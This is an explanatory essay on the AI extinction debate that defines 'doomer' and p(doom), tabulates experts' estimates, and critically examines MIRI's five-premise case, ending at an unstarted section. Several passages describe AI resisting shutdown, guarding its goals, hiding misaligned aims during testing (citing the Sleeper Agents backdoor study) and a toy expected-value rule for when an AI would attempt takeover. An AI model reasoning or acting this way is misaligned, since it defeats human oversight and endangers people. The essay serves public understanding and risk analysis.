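# AI doomers and non-doomers: the dispute over superintelligence and how people respond to the risk

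## What "doomer" means and how to read a probability of doom

The dispute over whether artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity reached a mass audience in September 2026, when AI researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered that his colleagues routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. The people who argue about those odds share a small technical vocabulary but don't always use it to mean the same things.

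Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable human. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and people define it differently. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he means an AI better than the best human at every mental task. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 review of expert statements by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, reports that some experts instead mean an AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. An AI may be dangerous before it meets either definition. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, holds that an AI becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses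 people at enough things, even if it still does others badly (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Alignment in this sense does not guarantee safety, because a perfectly aligned system will help a user who wants to make a biological weapon. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) separates two broad paths to catastrophe, in which humans either weaponise a very powerful AI or lose control of it. Some estimates of the danger cover both paths, while others cover only loss of control. For example, Amadori and colleagues note that the 10–25% estimate from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, includes intentional misuse.

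Extinction means that every human dies. An existential catastrophe is a wider category that includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as survival under the lasting control of machines. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines existential risks as those comparable to human extinction, or worse than it, in moral significance. "Catastrophe" alone is a looser term still. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarises interviews that Business Insider held with six AI safety specialists in November 2026. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind, thinks an AI catastrophe is quite likely within five years if governments and companies neglect precautions, but he means one on the scale of the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people and was nowhere near an existential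 catastrophe.

### The label

In arguments about climate change, a "doomer" is someone who thinks collapse is unavoidable and effort against it pointless. In debates about AI, people have used the word in at least three senses. In the broadest, a doomer is anyone who finds extinction by AI plausible enough to make sacrifices to prevent it. In a narrower sense, a doomer thinks extinction is likely. The third sense is the fatalist one from the climate debate, which persists mostly as a misunderstanding.

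The broad sense of "doomer" includes even some people who run AI companies. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. The fatalist sense fits almost nobody. Soares puts the chance of extinction within a decade above one half, but in Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* he says "I don't think it's inevitable" and describes his work as an attempt to stop it.

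"Doomer" is mostly a label that people apply to others. Jon Bateman, for example, introduced Soares as "one of the world's leading AI doomers" when he interviewed him for a podcast of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Many people who are called doomers dislike the name, partly because it is an insult. It also suggests that their view comes from a gloomy temperament rather than an argument, and that they have given up. And it makes them sound hostile to technology in general, though many of them are enthusiastic about progress with one exception. Soares, for example, would halt the training of general-purpose AI systems but wants narrow AI for cancer research and safer self-driving cars.

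Even when people use it politely, "doomer" conflates a forecast (will superintelligence kill us?) with a policy view (should anyone build it?). The public radio reporter Martin Kaste makes the usual connection in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, where he writes of "AI Doomers" who say it is time to hit the brakes. But people can expect disaster without opposing development, or oppose development without expecting disaster. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and works at a company that builds frontier AI. Someone else might put the chance at 1% and want a ban, because they think nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's life at those odds. A few people even expect AI to displace humanity and do not mind, because they regard it as the next step in the evolution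 of intelligence. Henri Mattila appears in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interview with Krueger, as a sceptic of "both doomsday scenarios and political overreach", but a person can easily doubt one without doubting the other.

The word "doomer" is most useful when it describes only a person's forecast. In this sense, a doomer thinks that superintelligence built by anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction. Anyone who does not expect that outcome is a non-doomer, whatever they want governments to do about AI.

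### From two sides to a spectrum

Non-doomers are a very mixed group, though the usual division into two sides hides most of their differences. The forum post *p(doom) ranges from 10 to 99 depending on who you ask*, whose writer built a tool for searching 392 podcast episodes, argues that most discussions reduce the disagreement to "doomers vs optimists" when the AI safety community itself cannot agree on how worried to be.

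Aryeh Englander, who works on AI risk analysis, made an early attempt at a better classification. He sorted experts into doomers, worriers and dismissers, though he called the scheme very oversimplified. Doomers think humanity is almost certainly doomed, usually because they believe intelligence has some core ingredient that an AI either has or lacks. They expect that an AI with this ingredient will quickly surpass humans and that every safety method that worked on weaker systems will then fail. Worriers have many fears, from the erosion of democracy to a machine takeover, and their estimates of the probability of doom range from under 0.1% to over 90%. Dismissers think the risk deserves no weight in policy. Some expect dangerous AI to be very far off or easy to control. Others concede that the problem may be large but dislike the proposed remedies even more.

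The scheme captures the variety of reasons, but its middle camp is far too big. Englander guessed that this camp held most people who work on AI safety or policy. It includes both someone at 0.1% and someone at 90%, while someone at 95% who believes in the core ingredient belongs to a different camp. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has proposed sorting people by number alone, into "fractionalists" (below 2%), "wary" (2% to 20%), "alarmed" (20% to 80%) and "grim" (above 80%). This is tidier, but it leaves out people's reasons and assumes that all the numbers measure the same thing.

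Amadori and colleagues, who work at the AI company Conjecture and at ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, instead sort views by expected outcome. Under what they call the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence controls it and can overpower every rival. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence and dies out or is permanently disempowered. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but leaves states and economies recognisable. This division shows a similarity that a scale from fear to hope hides: believers in dominance and believers in extinction largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, though they disagree about whether anyone can keep control of it.

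For most purposes, non-doomers fall into three groups. The concerned middle puts the chance of catastrophe well above zero but below one half. Sceptics doubt that superintelligence will arrive soon, is a coherent idea, or could wipe out humanity. Optimists expect very capable AI that is controllable and beneficial. Doomers and these three groups lie on a spectrum, with many people near the borders. For example, someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away may still think it would be deadly.

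### What a p(doom) is

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as extinction, written in the standard notation of probability theory. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site of the "rationalist" community, whose members have debated AI risk for many years. For more than a decade it was that community's shorthand and something of a dark joke. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public. Critics find the term too ambiguous to measure anything, and some think people quote their number to show that they belong to the group that takes the question seriously.

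A probability of doom expresses a degree of belief, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a failure rate. According to Axios, Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess". Axios also observes that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The observation is fair, but if one in ten is a person's best guess, that person should treat it as one in ten in a decision made today, whether it comes from crash records or a hunch. A hunch should change a good deal with each new piece of evidence, though, while one more safe flight hardly changes an estimate based on thousands of flights.

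Many published p(doom) figures can't be usefully compared, mainly because they are incomplete. A p(doom) is meaningful only when it comes with an outcome, a time span and any conditions. The *List of p(doom) values* kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, warns that people define the term differently and often leave out the time horizon. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Soares and MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, includes an estimate of 50% over "an undefined time period".

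Lists also mislead when they omit what an estimate measures. Amadori and colleagues list Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, at 50% for extinction from loss of control. But in 2023 Christiano gave roughly 50% to humanity having irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and only about 20% to most or all people dying. The same list has Hinton at 50%, while Axios has him at 10–20%. Both figures have a basis, since Hinton explained in 2024 that his independent impression was above 50% and that he lowered his estimate to 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of others.

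The estimates in the table come originally from interviews with the people listed or from their own posts. Those for Yampolskiy, Krueger, Mowshowitz and Gleave are taken from Mint's summary of the Business Insider interviews, which agrees with a second summary, *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Ημέρα.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Time span | Condition | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
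| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist, University of Louisville | 99.9% | Human extinction | Next century | Humanity does not fundamentally change course | November 2026, Mint |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | Over 50% | Human extinction | Under ten years | None reported | October 2026, Mint |
| David Krueger, head of the nonprofit Evitable | Over 50% | Human extinction | "Potentially" within five years | Governments do not change course (from his interview with Mattila) | November 2026, Mint |
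| Zvi Mowshowitz, AI analyst, Balsa Research | About 70% | Catastrophe or extinction | His lifetime, with much of the risk 2 to 20 years away | None reported | November 2026, Mint |
| Adam Gleave, head of the research nonprofit FAR.AI | 15%, of which 5% soon | Catastrophe or extinction | Several decades; the 5% covers the next few years | None reported | November 2026, Mint |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20%; about 10% | Human extinction | None given for 10–20%; a decade for 10% | None reported | Reported September 2026, Axios; October 2026, Mint |
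| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | All humans killed | Next decade | None stated | September 2026, CBS News |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer, AMI Labs | No number: "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", undefined | None given | None given | Reported September 2026, Axios |

Hubinger qualified his figure. According to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he considers the risk from present models low and worries about superintelligence that arises when AI improves AI. Krueger thinks humanity could lose control of advanced AI as early as this year or next, with extinction following later. Of the people in the table, only Soares, Hinton and Hubinger give a figure for the same outcome over about the same span, so only their figures can be compared directly.

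### Putting different spans on one scale

For the rest some arithmetic helps. The annual hazard, *h*, is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year, provided it has not happened before. Suppose that *h* is the same every year. Humanity then gets through one year with probability 1 − *h*, and through *T* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. If someone's probability of catastrophe over those *T* years is *p*, the chance of getting through them is also 1 − *p*. Setting the two equal and solving for *h* gives

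*h* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*).

Yampolskiy's 99.9% over a century leaves a survival chance of 0.001. The hundredth root of 0.001 is about 0.933, so the annual hazard *h* is about 6.7%. If we take Soares's estimate as exactly 50% over ten years, the tenth root of 0.5 is also about 0.933, so *h* is again about 6.7%. Spread evenly, the two estimates imply the same yearly risk, and Yampolskiy's sounds higher only because it covers a longer period. Hubinger's 10% over ten years gives an *h* of about 1%, which is lower than Soares's by a factor of more than six. Axios credits Yampolskiy with an even higher estimate of 99.99%, but over a century that would raise *h* only to 8.8%.

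These calculations assume that the risk is spread evenly over the years, which hardly anyone in the dispute believes. If it isn't, each year has its own hazard, and the chance of surviving is the product (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*_*T*). Very different sequences of hazards can have the same product. Gleave's two figures are an example. If "the next few years" means five and "several decades" means thirty, his hazard is about 1% a year at first and about 0.4% a year afterwards, and the even-spread average of 0.5% describes neither period. Or suppose that superintelligence arrives in the eighth year from now and that humanity then faces one all-or-nothing test with even odds. The ten-year total is 50%, as in Soares's case, but the hazard is zero for seven years, 50% in the eighth and perhaps zero afterwards. For anyone deciding what to do in the next seven years, that is very different from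 a steady 6.7% a year.

For the same reason, it is a mistake to apply the formula beyond the period the speaker gave. A steady hazard of 1% a year compounds to about 63% over a century, but Hubinger has not made that claim. If he thinks the danger lies mainly in the first encounter with superintelligence, his figure for the century could be only slightly higher than his figure for the decade.

The condition attached to a probability can matter even more than the time span it covers. Yampolskiy's 99.9% applies if humanity does not fundamentally change course. Someone who accepts that figure, but gives humanity an even chance of changing course and thinks that doing so would remove the danger, would put the overall probability for the century at about 50%. The annual hazard would then fall from 6.7% to about 0.7%, below Hubinger's, even though this person agrees with Yampolskiy about what unrestrained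 AI would do.

People who give a probability of doom usually leave out its most important condition, which is that someone builds superintelligence. If AI can cause extinction only through superintelligence, then the chance of extinction within ten years is the chance that someone builds superintelligence in that time, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone in that time if built. A person who gives superintelligence a 15% chance of arriving and a 70% chance of killing everyone if it arrives ends up at about 10%. So does a person who is sure that it will arrive and gives it a 10% chance of killing everyone. The first is a doomer who expects slow progress, and the second belongs to the concerned middle. A figure above 50%, like Soares's, requires both factors to be above 50%, so on this assumption he must think that superintelligence will probably arrive within the decade and that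 it will probably kill everyone if it does. HeMade a claim only about lethality when he told Mounk that if anyone builds superintelligence, the most likely outcome is that everybody on the planet dies. That could be true even if nobody managed to build it for a hundred years.

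## The case that superintelligence would kill everyone

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that superintelligence would kill everyone in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, notes in his 2025 review that their claim doesn't specify when superintelligence will arrive, which technique will produce it, or by what steps it would kill people. They compare humanity's position to that of a beginner playing against Stockfish, the top chess program. The beginner can't predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that it will win.

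MIRI's *The Problem*, which the institute put online in February 2025 and wrote independently of the book, makes much the same case and attaches a number to it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. The case rests on five premises:

1. Developers grow modern AI by training it, so nobody writes its goals.
2. Training an AI to behave well does not fix what it will pursue once it has new options.
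3. Most goals give an AI reasons to gain resources and to keep people from stopping it.
4. An agent much smarter than humanity would win a conflict with it.
5. Humanity cannot repeat its first attempt at superintelligence after a failure.

In MIRI's sense, an AI has a goal if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome. So the chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning, though it presumably has no feelings about winning. The first two premises concern which goals a superintelligence would have, and the next two concern how it would pursue them. The fifth is that people could not learn from the mistake. Someone who finds each premise fairly likely could still doubt that all five are true.

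### Premise 1: nobody writes the goals

A programmer can usually point to the line of code that makes a traditional program do something. A neural network instead contains billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. Developers give the network a piece of text and have it predict what comes next. A procedure called gradient descent then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have improved the prediction, and adjusts it accordingly. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network writes fluent prose. Further training rewards the answers that people rate highly. Nobody needs to know what a particular parameter does at any stage. Hinton, whom MIRI quotes, compares designing the learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution, because people chose the process that produced the network.

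Hardly anyone disputes this. Developers can write down the values they hope for, but they still have to train the system and see whether its behaviour matches. The premise would be false if they could read an AI's goals from its parameters and edit them, which is a long-term hope of the field called mechanistic interpretability. MIRI quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who both wrote in June 2024 that researchers were far from that point. Their remarks are more than two years old and don't show how well researchers understand today's networks. Premise 1 doesn't by itself imply danger, since nobody writes the goals of a guide dog either.

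### Premise 2: good behaviour in training may not last

Developers can reward only what an AI does, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose people rate a chatbot's answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the high ratings. A chatbot that aims to help people will score well, and so will one that aims to make people say it helped. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the training data cannot separate these two aims. They think recent chatbots' flattery of users, including users at risk of psychosis, shows that training has produced something closer to the second aim.

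They also expect training to produce crude drives before sophisticated ones. A squirrel hoards nuts because it has an urge to hoard nuts. To hoard them as part of a plan to pass on its genes, it would need to understand winter, food, mating and the links between them, and its ancestors had to survive many winters without a brain capable of that. Natural selection produced the urge first because it was simpler.

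Human beings are the authors' main example. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, but people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. They want tasty food, sex, friendship and much else that used to go along with reproductive success. When fruit was the sweetest food around, someone seeking sweetness would have eaten much the same things as someone seeking nutrition. Then people invented artificial sweeteners, which taste sweet without the calories, and contraception, which lets them have sex without having children. These new options exposed a gap that had always existed between what natural selection favoured and what people wanted. A superintelligence would have far more options than any system has during training.

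MIRI divides the alignment problem into two parts. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable AI to pursue. Inner alignment is the problem of getting any chosen goal into the AI. Stories about genies who grant wishes too literally concern outer alignment, but MIRI thinks developers are nowhere near facing that problem because they can't yet give an AI a goal of their choosing.

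On this view, testing is of limited use because an AI that understands its situation has a reason to behave well while people are watching. MIRI compares this to testing the honesty of a candidate for high office by giving him power in a board game while he knows you are watching. Its evidence includes the "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024, in which Anthropic researchers gave a model secret instructions in training and found that it could keep them secret during evaluations. The experiment shows that a hidden aim can survive testing, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training would create one, because the researchers put the aim there themselves.

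Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the evolution analogy is inexact. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of the supplement, they point out that natural selection has to fit everything it passes on into about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much. They think this difference makes matters worse. With so little room in the genome, it was simpler for evolution to produce people who really care about their friends than people with complete instructions for faking it, but a model trained by gradient descent has room for those instructions.

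This is a good reason not to expect an AI to become kind the way people did, but a weaker reason to expect failure, since the extra room also lets developers specify far more of the behaviour they want.

Premise 2 would be false if training instilled roughly the intended goal and the AI kept to it in situations unlike any it had encountered. A rough match may be enough. Parents never pass on their values exactly, yet children rarely kill their parents. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore requires the AI's goals to be so far from the intended ones that a world arranged to suit those goals would have no place for people.

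### Premise 3: instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give an agent the same useful sub-goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described several such "drives" in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the idea. MIRI illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person who stands in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. If someone switches the AI off, the ball is less likely to reach the top, so the AI has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't fear death. If someone gives the AI a new goal, the ball will probably stay at the bottom, so the AI also has a reason to protect its current goal. More energy, money and influence would help it overcome later obstacles, so it has a reason to seek them whether or not it values power for its own sake.

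A toy calculation shows why the claim covers so many goals. Suppose an AI can either accept shutdown, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on and choose among *n* other outcomes. If we pick its goal at random, so that each of the *n* + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, then the probability that its favourite requires it to stay on is

*n*/(*n* + 1).

If shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leaves 99 others open, 99% of randomly chosen goals favour staying on. But developers don't choose goals at random. If training makes an AI favour the outcome in which it obeys a shutdown command, the number of other outcomes doesn't matter. Premise 3 therefore depends on premise 2, or at least on developers having little control over an AI's goals.

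A reason to seek power is also not yet a decision to seize it. Score the AI's goal at 1 if a takeover succeeds and at 0 if it fails, and let *c* be the score if the AI keeps cooperating with people. If *q* is the probability that a takeover would succeed, then the attempt has an expected score of *q*, and an AI that cares only about its goal will make the attempt when

*q* > *c*.

An AI that can achieve 90% of what it wants under human control (*c* = 0.9) needs a better than 90% chance of success (*q* > 0.9) for rebellion to be worthwhile. This is fairly reassuring for weak systems. But if premise 4 is right, *q* is close to 1 for a superintelligence, and then even a slight conflict with human plans is enough to make rebellion worthwhile. An AI with modest aims might get everything it wants by cooperating, in which case *c* is 1 and it never rebels. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect a messy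 mixture of aims, and if more resources would always serve even one of those aims better, *c* is below 1.

The calculation assumes that the AI cares about long-term outcomes. It might instead follow rules about how to act now, such as "answer the question truthfully and stop", regardless of what happens afterwards. MIRI replies that companies want AI for long and difficult projects, and that nothing can complete such a project unless it returns to its objective after every unexpected setback. This reply is persuasive up to a point, but an AI can be persistent about building a bridge and still treat an order to stop as final. *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), presents the power-seeking argument as one that holds only under certain assumptions.

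### Premise 4: the smarter side wins

MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI expects such a nation to beat humanity through better technology, as a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one.

MIRI concedes that a civilisation thinking ten thousand times faster would not invent things ten thousand times faster, because technology also requires experiments, which take time. But fast thinkers can get by with fewer experiments. The designers of space probes already do this by planning carefully and running simulations instead of launching one probe after another. A superintelligence could also favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which allow much quicker tests than anything on a human scale.

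The evidence that machines overtake people quickly comes largely from games. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to surpassing every human player in three days. It could learn this fast because the rules of Go are fully known and a computer can play millions of games against itself. Nobody can simulate biology that well, let alone war or politics.

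The comparison with chess has another weakness. Stockfish beats everyone from an equal starting position, but a grandmaster who starts a queen ahead will normally beat Stockfish. Humanity would also start with an advantage, because it controls the factories, the armies and the power supply. MIRI answers that a superintelligence would avoid a fair or early fight by staying undetected or making itself indispensable until it could strike decisively. It could also prepare many plans at once, and only one would have to work. People might well give up their advantage themselves by connecting AI to more and more of the economy.

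Premise 4 would be false if the gains from extra intelligence shrank soon after the human level, or if physical bottlenecks left people enough time to notice an attack and respond. It would also be false in practice if defenders had similarly capable AI systems that stayed on their side, though anyone who accepts premise 2 will doubt that those systems would.

### Premise 5: only one attempt

Engineers normally make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method stops working when an AI first becomes able to take over, because if its goals are wrong, the people who would fix it will be dead. Yudkowsky returned to the point in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), which prompted a long argument on LessWrong. One participant defined a critical try as an attempt that is itself likely to prevent further attempts. Launching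 a superintelligence fits this definition because the superintelligence could stop its makers from launching another. A mission to deflect an asteroid need not fit it, since there may be time to send a second mission if the first one misses.

People who make this case favour a comparison with space probes. Mars Observer, an American probe lost in 1993, had builders with plenty of experience of earlier spacecraft, but none of the fault that destroyed it in the place where it occurred. The probe failed after vapour had built up for eleven months without any sensor detecting it, and by then nobody could reach the spacecraft to repair it.

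The most common objection is that people can practise on weaker AIs. Responding to an earlier list of Yudkowsky's arguments, Paul Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often switches between claiming that the first critical try has to succeed and claiming that nobody can learn anything about alignment before it. Sam Marks added that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to study the problem. Joe Carlsmith likewise argued that developers might catch AIs trying to take over and learn from that. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had never denied any of this, and that what matters is whether people will learn enough.

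They are right that this is the question, but pointing it out doesn't answer it. Another participant in the same discussion said the disagreement is about how much of what researchers learn from AIs that can't take over will still hold for AIs that can. The idea of a critical try doesn't settle how much will. A single attempt can also succeed. France had one chance to stop the German invasion of 1940 from behind the Maginot Line, but Germany also had one chance to get past it, and its plan worked. Premise 5 implies that an error would be fatal, but the other premises are needed to show that an error is likely.

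The speed of progress matters too. If AI jumps from harmless to unstoppable within weeks, the last safe system will be a poor guide to the first dangerous one. If the change takes years, researchers can study many systems in between and use some of them to help with the work. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* objected that MIRI assumes a very fast jump and therefore leaves out important steps. MIRI expects fast progress because AI systems will increasingly do the research that improves AI, and because adding ten times as much computing power can be nearly as simple as connecting ten times as many chips. It also argues that a slow change would not save us, because an AI that can't yet win has a strong reason to wait. Premise 5 would fail if people could reliably detect that kind of waiting. Developers could switch off an AI they caught plotting and learn from it, which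 is why some participants in the LessWrong debate put much of their remaining hope in interpretability.

### Extinction without hatred

Suppose all five premises are true, and a superintelligence with alien goals has permanently escaped human control. Why would it kill people instead of ignoring them?

MIRI's first answer is that an AI could use what people need to live, including sunlight, water, air and the atoms in their bodies, for nearly any other purpose. It could take these without hating people, just as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site without hating it or caring whether it survives. The second answer is that an AI could kill everyone as a side effect. If it built self-replicating factories at an exponential rate, their waste heat alone could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. In his 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares added that people who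 have just built one superintelligence might build another that could rival the first. The first would find it easier to get rid of the people than to prepare for whatever they build next.

Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superintelligence might keep people around to trade with. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to produce. MIRI replies that the law applies only while the stronger party gains more by trading than by taking what the other has. Horses worked for people for thousands of years, but after the car arrived, people turned the surplus horses into glue rather than finding them new work.

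The reply is sound about trade but leaves out affection. Horses still exist because some people like them. *Book Review* (2025), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, similarly complains that the book has no compelling explanation for why humans keep monkeys around when eliminating them might serve human aims better. Even slight concern for humans might be enough for a superintelligence to spare them, because the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light and the superintelligence could have the rest. Yudkowsky answered in a 2024 essay that billionaires don't give a stranger 77 dollars merely because it is a tiny fraction of their wealth. They would need to care about the stranger at least a little, and he sees no reason why an AI would care about humans.

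The final step therefore depends on whether an AI trained on human writing and human approval would end up with no concern for people or a weak, distorted concern for them. Weak concern might lead it to spare humanity, but people might not like the result.

### Why companies would build it anyway, and what would stop them

If the case is strong, it seems odd that intelligent people are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build superintelligence. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, declined to guess at the private motives of company heads when asked about them on the Clearer Thinking podcast. But he pointed out that many of them wrote about superintelligence long before they were billionaires and say publicly that it would be enormously good for humanity. On that account, they mean well and think the benefits would be huge and the danger manageable.

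Competition pushes even cautious companies to continue. A company that stops doesn't stop its rivals, so each can tell itself that the technology is coming anyway and had better be built by someone responsible. MIRI thinks the premise of the race is mistaken, because a country that built superintelligence with present methods couldn't control it or use it against others, as it could with most weapons. In its view, it therefore makes no difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship gets there first. Since nobody knows where the point of no return lies, each further step can look as safe and as profitable as the last.

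MIRI also believes AI companies have not tried hard to solve the problem. When OpenAI announced a team for aligning superintelligence in July 2023, it wrote that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". The company disbanded the team ten months later, after a wave of resignations, and its former co-leader Jan Leike accused OpenAI of cutting corners on safety. But one company's behavior at one time can't show that every company will behave the same way once the danger is more obvious.

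Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt. MIRI asks governments to track the specialised chips that advanced AI requires, to confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and to prepare an "off switch", the legal and physical means to shut down the most advanced projects everywhere. Their book suggests that nobody should own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that states should be willing, as a last resort, to use force to destroy a data centre that violates the ban. The book's supplement includes a draft treaty.

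On this view, a ban by the United States and a few allies would not be enough, because a superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone. The ban is meant to be temporary. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* says that humanity should build superintelligence someday, after coming to understand it far better. MIRI thinks this could easily take several generations of researchers.

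### Yampolskiy's argument is different

Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of extinction at 99.9%, would not consider several generations enough. EA Crux Project's *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*, an online guide to the arguments, lists him as holding that a superintelligence cannot be controlled. Yudkowsky and Soares think people don't yet know how to build a safe superintelligence, whereas Yampolskiy thinks there is no way to do it, so the only safe policy is never to build one.

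In his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, Roman Yampolskiy likens lasting control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and gives several reasons why he thinks such control is impossible. People can't predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, because anyone who could would be just as smart. They can't fully understand its explanations, which will be either too complicated to follow or too simple to be accurate. And they can't verify once and for all a system that keeps learning and rewriting itself.

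He also thinks that control and safety conflict. If you tell a self-driving car to stop, one that obeys literally will brake in the middle of a motorway. A better one will wait for a safe place, and a better one still will predict that you need a toilet and drive to the next service station. Each version is safer or more helpful than the one before, but leaves more of the decision to the machine.

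Much of the argument depends on the word "lasting". Any fixed yearly chance of failure, however small, makes failure nearly certain in the long run, but the chance could fall over time. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance of failure never reaches 2%. Failure is certain in the long run only if the yearly risks add up to infinity or the risk in some year is 100%. Yampolskiy therefore has to show that people, and the AI systems helping them, could not reduce the risk fast enough.

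Impossibility results also tend to prove less than they seem to. Rice's theorem, for instance, shows that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. But developers only need to check one program, and they can try to design it so that checking is feasible. Yampolskiy makes a decent case that nobody can guarantee control for ever, but a 99.9% chance of extinction within a century depends on the much stronger claim that control will fail in a way that kills everyone.

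### Where reviewers pressed hardest

Most reviewers of the book granted that people grow AI without writing its goals. The premise they attacked most was the second. In a review for Lawfare in December 2025, Jakub Kraus called the central thesis unproven because it depends on three questions that the authors don't settle, and his first was how hard alignment is. (The others were whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.)

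The relevant chapter relies mainly on an analogy with evolution to persuade readers, and much of the trouble with its argument comes from that analogy. The LessWrong post *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* proposes that training is less like natural selection than like breeding animals, in which people choose the traits they want and often get them. One reply is that a breeder starts with a well-understood animal, such as a dog, whereas AI developers start with nothing so familiar. The authors respond that their conclusion does not require AI to resemble animals. They use squirrels and sweeteners to illustrate how selecting for behaviour can produce unintended drives, and they expect any method of growing a superintelligence to run into complications of some kind.

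But then the reader needs some other reason to think the complications will be fatal. Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for Asterisk magazine, found the book full of "premises that aren't fully explained" and less coherent than the authors' earlier writing. Some of this is because the book is short and written for the general public, and many objections are dealt with in the supplement instead. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025) that MIRI believes the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a blunt one.

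The supplement fills some of the gaps. For example, it uses gradient descent to explain why human kindness may not carry over to machines, which is an argument about mechanisms rather than an analogy. Premise 3 also has a real argument behind it, provided the AI pursues long-term outcomes. The confidence in premise 4 rests on examples from chess and past wars, and premise 5 is close to true by definition for any AI that can kill its makers. Premise 2 is supported by good examples of goals that missed their target, but the argument offers no way to measure how far a superintelligence's goals would miss. The confidence that everyone would die depends on that distance being large.

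## The case for a serious but uncertain risk

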